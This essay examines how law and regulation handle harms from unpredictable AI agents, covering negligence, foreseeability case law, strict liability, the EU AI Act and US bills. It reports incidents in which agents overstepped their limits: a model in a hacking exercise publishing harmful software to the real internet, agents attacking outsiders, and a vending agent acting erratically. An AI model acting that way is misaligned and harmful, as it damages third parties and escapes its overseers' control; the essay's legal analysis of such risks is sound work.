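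Regulators can prohibit systems that are too capable without forecasting what a particular agent would do, but they need a way to tell in advance which systems those are. If tests can't settle that, they have to rely on something else, such as the computing power used in training. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to regulate agents, argues that thresholds based on training compute miss the ability a model gains by reasoning for longer when people use it. It proposes regulating agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out on their own. That length is easier to observe, but it is an imperfect guide, since the invoice agent might take forty steps without ever planning more than four ahead.

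It is also unclear what counts as building such an agent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system trained one step at a time can still behave coherently over many steps, as language models do when they write paragraphs one word at a time. Someone could take a model not trained for long-term planning and run it in a loop with a list of goals and a memory. A ban only on training would not cover this, while a ban on such loops would apply to software that many programmers could write in an afternoon.

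How much we would lose by banning these agents depends on how useful long-term planning is. If Barak and Edelman are right that agents capable of it would have little advantage over people with short-term AI tools, we would lose little, but the agents would also be less dangerous than Cohen and colleagues fear. A large advantage would strengthen the case for a ban, but it would also give companies and countries more reason to break it.

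No such ban had become law in the United States by early December 2026, although some members of Congress wanted to prohibit the most capable systems. Developers have continued to build agents that work for longer with less supervision. The six cybersecurity agencies take a milder position than Cohen and colleagues. In their guidance, the agencies accept that organisations will adopt agents and advise them to start with low-risk tasks.

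## Foreseeability and legal responsibility

When an agent harms someone, the victim may sue the agent's developer or the organisation that used it. In Britain and the United States the usual claim is negligence, which generally fails if no reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm. An unpredictable agent could therefore leave its victims without compensation.

Much depends on whether a court describes the harm broadly, as an attack on outsiders, or narrowly, as the exact chain of events.

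### What a victim has to show

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The breach must also have caused the harm, and the harm must not be too remote from it, an issue that American courts usually call proximate cause. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and remoteness, but not to whether the breach caused the harm. The test of foreseeability is objective, so not having thought of a risk is no defence if a reasonable developer would have thought of it.

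For breach, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbour. A person is careless to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a laboratory could spend $2,000 checking that a hacking exercise has no internet connection. Without the check, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent does $5 million of damage to outsiders. P × L is $5,000, so skipping the check is careless.

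Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it shows why an overseer who cannot predict an agent's moves may still be negligent. P covers harm to anyone by any route, so the laboratory can be negligent without knowing who would be hurt. Duty and remoteness can be harder for a victim to establish because they concern that particular person and the particular harm.

### Three accidents

In 1924 Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a station platform in Brooklyn when two railway guards helped a man with a parcel onto a moving train. The parcel, which contained fireworks, fell and exploded, and a heavy scale toppled onto her. A jury awarded her $6,000. In 1928 New York's highest court reversed the award by four votes to three, holding that the guards had breached no duty to her because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing well away from it. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo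 wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that courts should limit liability through proximate cause rather than duty. Many American states have followed Andrews on that point.

In 1951 the crew of a ship called the Wagon Mound carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, and it later caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known this oil would burn on water, though anyone could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire because fire was an unforeseeable kind of damage. It rejected an English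 rule from 1921 that made careless people liable for all direct consequences of their actions, even those they could not have foreseen.

Hughes v Lord Advocate began in Edinburgh in 1958, when Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside to explore. The lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned the younger boy, who was eight. In 1963 the House of Lords decided for the boy because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from a lamp, even though the explosion of paraffin vapour that caused them was not foreseeable.

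### The security company's claim

Suppose the security company whose scanner ran Claude Mythos 5's harmful package sued Anthropic for negligence. A court would apply the law of only one place, but both sides could use arguments from all three cases.

Anthropic could compare the company to Palsgraf, because the company had nothing to do with the exercise and Anthropic did not know the company's scanner was at risk. The company could reply that the guards saw only a parcel wrapped in newspaper, whereas Anthropic knew it was running an agent whose task was to break into computers. One of Cardozo's examples supports the company. He wrote that reckless driving is negligent on a crowded street but might not be on a racecourse, because the danger depends on who is within range. Similarly, an attack in a sealed exercise endangers nobody outside it, while the same attack on the open internet can reach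 many people. The dispute would then be mostly about breach, specifically whether it was reasonable for Anthropic to believe the exercise was sealed when it was relying largely on one layer of protection.

The Wagon Mound also seems to favour the company. Breaking into computers is the most obvious thing an escaped hacking agent might do, so the intrusion is more like the fouled wharf than the fire. A more distant victim would have a weaker claim. If the company had switched off its scanner after the intrusion, and an unrelated computer virus had then infected a hospital that relied on the scanner, a court might treat injuries to the hospital's patients as a different kind of harm.

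Hughes would help the company. If intrusion was a foreseeable kind of harm, it would not matter that nobody could have foreseen how publishing a package would lead to the company's database.

But courts do not always describe harm so broadly. In Doughty v Turner, decided a year after Hughes, a worker suffered burns when a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different danger and decided against the worker. Anthropic could ask a court to describe the intrusion just as narrowly:

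| Description of the harm | Was it foreseeable in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| An agent attacks outsiders | Probably |
| An agent publishes harmful software and outsiders install it | Arguably |
| A security company's scanner installs the software and leaks the company's login details | Hardly |

All these descriptions are true of the same event, but the broader ones are more probable because they cover more ways for harm to occur. Suppose an agent with an open connection could harm outsiders in 5,000 ways, each with a one in a million chance per test, and that no two can happen together. Nobody could be blamed for failing to foresee a particular one. But the chance of some harm in each test is 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.5%, which is high enough to justify a cheap precaution.

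The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US law, offers a less arbitrary way to choose the description. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Testers should seal off a hacking exercise because the agent might attack outsiders, so any attack on an outsider falls within that risk, whatever route the agent takes. This approach seems better in the security company's case because one precaution would have blocked every route.

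The company could still lose even if the harm was foreseeable, because courts in both countries often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence claims. The cost of investigating an intrusion may count as purely financial.

### Why victims might go uncompensated

Unpredictable agents may leave victims without a remedy even when nobody behaves badly. An agent has no money and nobody can sue it. The user may not have asked for the harmful action, and the developer may have tested the agent as carefully as any reasonable developer would and still been unable to predict it. If both took reasonable care, neither was negligent and the victim bears the loss. Better planners may make this more common by finding plans that fewer people would foresee.

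Victims also have trouble proving their claims. The security company did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told it, and Anthropic held the records of what the model did. Several firms may also share responsibility. Anthropic ran the model and Irregular built the exercise, so each could blame the other for the open connection.

A broad description of the harm solves only part of the problem, because a developer can foresee a harm without being careless. Suppose an agent harms someone in one run in 100,000, and no affordable precaution would reduce that rate. The developer should expect about ten victims over a million runs, but may not have been negligent towards any of them.

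California's law AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they took ordinary care, as the website Humanoid Liability points out, so a gap in liability remains.

### Public incidents as a warning

Each public incident makes it harder for the next defendant to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a thing. The court cases over the fire in Sydney Harbour show that different evidence about the same event can change the result. In a separate case, The Wagon Mound (No 2), owners of ships damaged in the fire presented different evidence about what the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have known. In 1966 the Privy Council found that a reasonable engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire and would not have ignored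 it, since preventing the spill would have cost nothing, so this time the ship's operators were liable.

Timing would matter in the same way for the incidents of 2026. Mythos 5's package dates from 18 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as the first reported cases of agents "going rogue". The UK AI Security Institute's agents began attacking outsiders on 25 July, after OpenAI's disclosure and four days after the institute published its own study of cheating. The institute would therefore find it harder than Anthropic to call such an attack unforeseeable.

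Anthropic's position is weaker than it looks from the dates, because its earliest incidents happened in April. The company had not noticed them, but a court could find that a reasonable developer would have checked its records sooner.

This reply does not help the first victims of a new kind of harm. A warning about hacking exercises is also of little use for predicting harm from, for example, agents that negotiate with each other. The public learned of these incidents largely because the organisations responsible disclosed them, and they may be less willing to do so if disclosure helps people sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one response, which is to give companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That might produce better warnings, but the people harmed in the meantime would lose their claims.

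### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant who causes a certain type of harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts have long applied this to dangerous activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. If a zoo's tiger escapes and bites someone, the zoo can be held liable even if it bought a good lock and nobody predicted whom the tiger would bite.

Strict liability also changes developers' incentives. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of harm in one run in 10,000, an average of $100 a run, even though its developer takes all reasonable care. The victims bear that cost under negligence law, but strict liability shifts it to the developer, which then has reason to cancel runs worth less than $100 to it and to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require.

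The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a template for a state or national law of this kind, covering developers of the most capable AI models. Victims could sue individually or as a group for up to six years after discovering an injury, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to other firms. Negligence and product liability already apply to these developers, and the proposed law would leave both in place, so the institute overstates the gap when it argues that they face almost none of the accountability that applies to far less dangerous activities.

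Foreseeability can still limit strict liability. In 1954 the Washington Supreme Court decided a case in which blasting had frightened mink on a nearby farm, causing the mothers to kill their young. Blasting is dangerous because it throws debris and shakes buildings, and the court held that strict liability did not extend to harm caused by the mink's reaction. A developer who was strictly liable for its agents' attacks might similarly not have to pay for a bizarre later consequence. The developer also cannot pay for harm beyond its assets and insurance, so strict liability may deter too little when the possible loss is enormous.

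A common objection to strict liability is that it is unfair to make people pay when they did nothing wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer from moral philosophy. It argues that someone who deploys an agent owes an explanation to the people it affects, regardless of fault, because the deployer had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Showing that the deployer also owes them money would take a further argument.

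### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, but it does not give victims a right to damages. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must assess the foreseeable risks of using them as intended and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes noticing anomalies, overriding outputs and stopping the system.

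None of these duties applied in early December 2026. That June, EU governments gave final approval to a delay. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Many agents will remain outside the rules even then. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but whether they are high-risk depends on what they are meant for. It gives the example of a vending machine that Anthropic let Claude run in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person, and tried to contact the company's security team when told that it was a computer program. Neither running a vending machine nor ordinary bookkeeping is on the Act's high-risk list, so a firm could use the invoice agent without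 either duty applying.

The concept of misuse also fits agents poorly. Mythos 5 went beyond its task when it published its package, although its overseers were using it more or less as intended and no user had put it to a forbidden use. A regulator could treat this as a foreseeable risk of intended use, but the provider would then have to anticipate what the agent might do as well as what people might do with it.

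*Regulating AI Agents* traces such problems to three assumptions behind the Act: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each firm involved has a clear role. If a colleague connects the invoice agent to a payment account, the first two assumptions fail. The third is doubtful because the model's developer may not know about the payment account, and the firm using the agent knows little about how the model was trained.

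Baum and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of human oversight with a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each message, she loses the time she hoped to save, but an occasional review may come too late to prevent harm. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its records and revise the rules. They argue that this is compatible with the Act's oversight duty. She would still have to foresee which situations need a rule.

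The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks with reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public safety. These rules are more relevant to agents that hack, but the Act generally exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how that exception applies to an exercise that testers wrongly believed was sealed off. The recent incidents have intensified debate about who is responsible for harm during testing, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

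The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation without proving fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has opted out of this defence.

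The security company could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A person might succeed with a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a small business that lost its accounts would have to rely on national law.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove negligence-type claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

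### The United States

The United States had no federal law on liability for AI agents in early December 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suing under existing laws as one of the main ways to get redress in the near term. Those are mostly state laws on negligence and defective products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The ruling did not establish that the developer was liable. *AI as a Product* also notes that an AI system may change after release, which makes it harder to identify the allegedly defective design.

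The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would let individuals sue AI developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn, and under strict liability (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

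The SAFE AI Act is broader. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasised emergency powers to stop dangerous models and civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it has just one Republican backer.

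Such a rule would help the security company, because it was a third party and Anthropic did not intend its model to publish harmful software on the real internet. Depending on the rule's final wording, it might no longer matter whether the security company was a foreseeable victim.

A rule about unintended actions might give less help to people harmed by an action that somebody intended. Suppose the office manager mistakenly tells the invoice agent to send a payment reminder to a customer's bank instead of the customer, and the bank then cuts off the customer's credit. The agent did what it was told, and only the effect was a surprise. The customer would probably have to sue the firm for negligence, and would again have to show that a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm.
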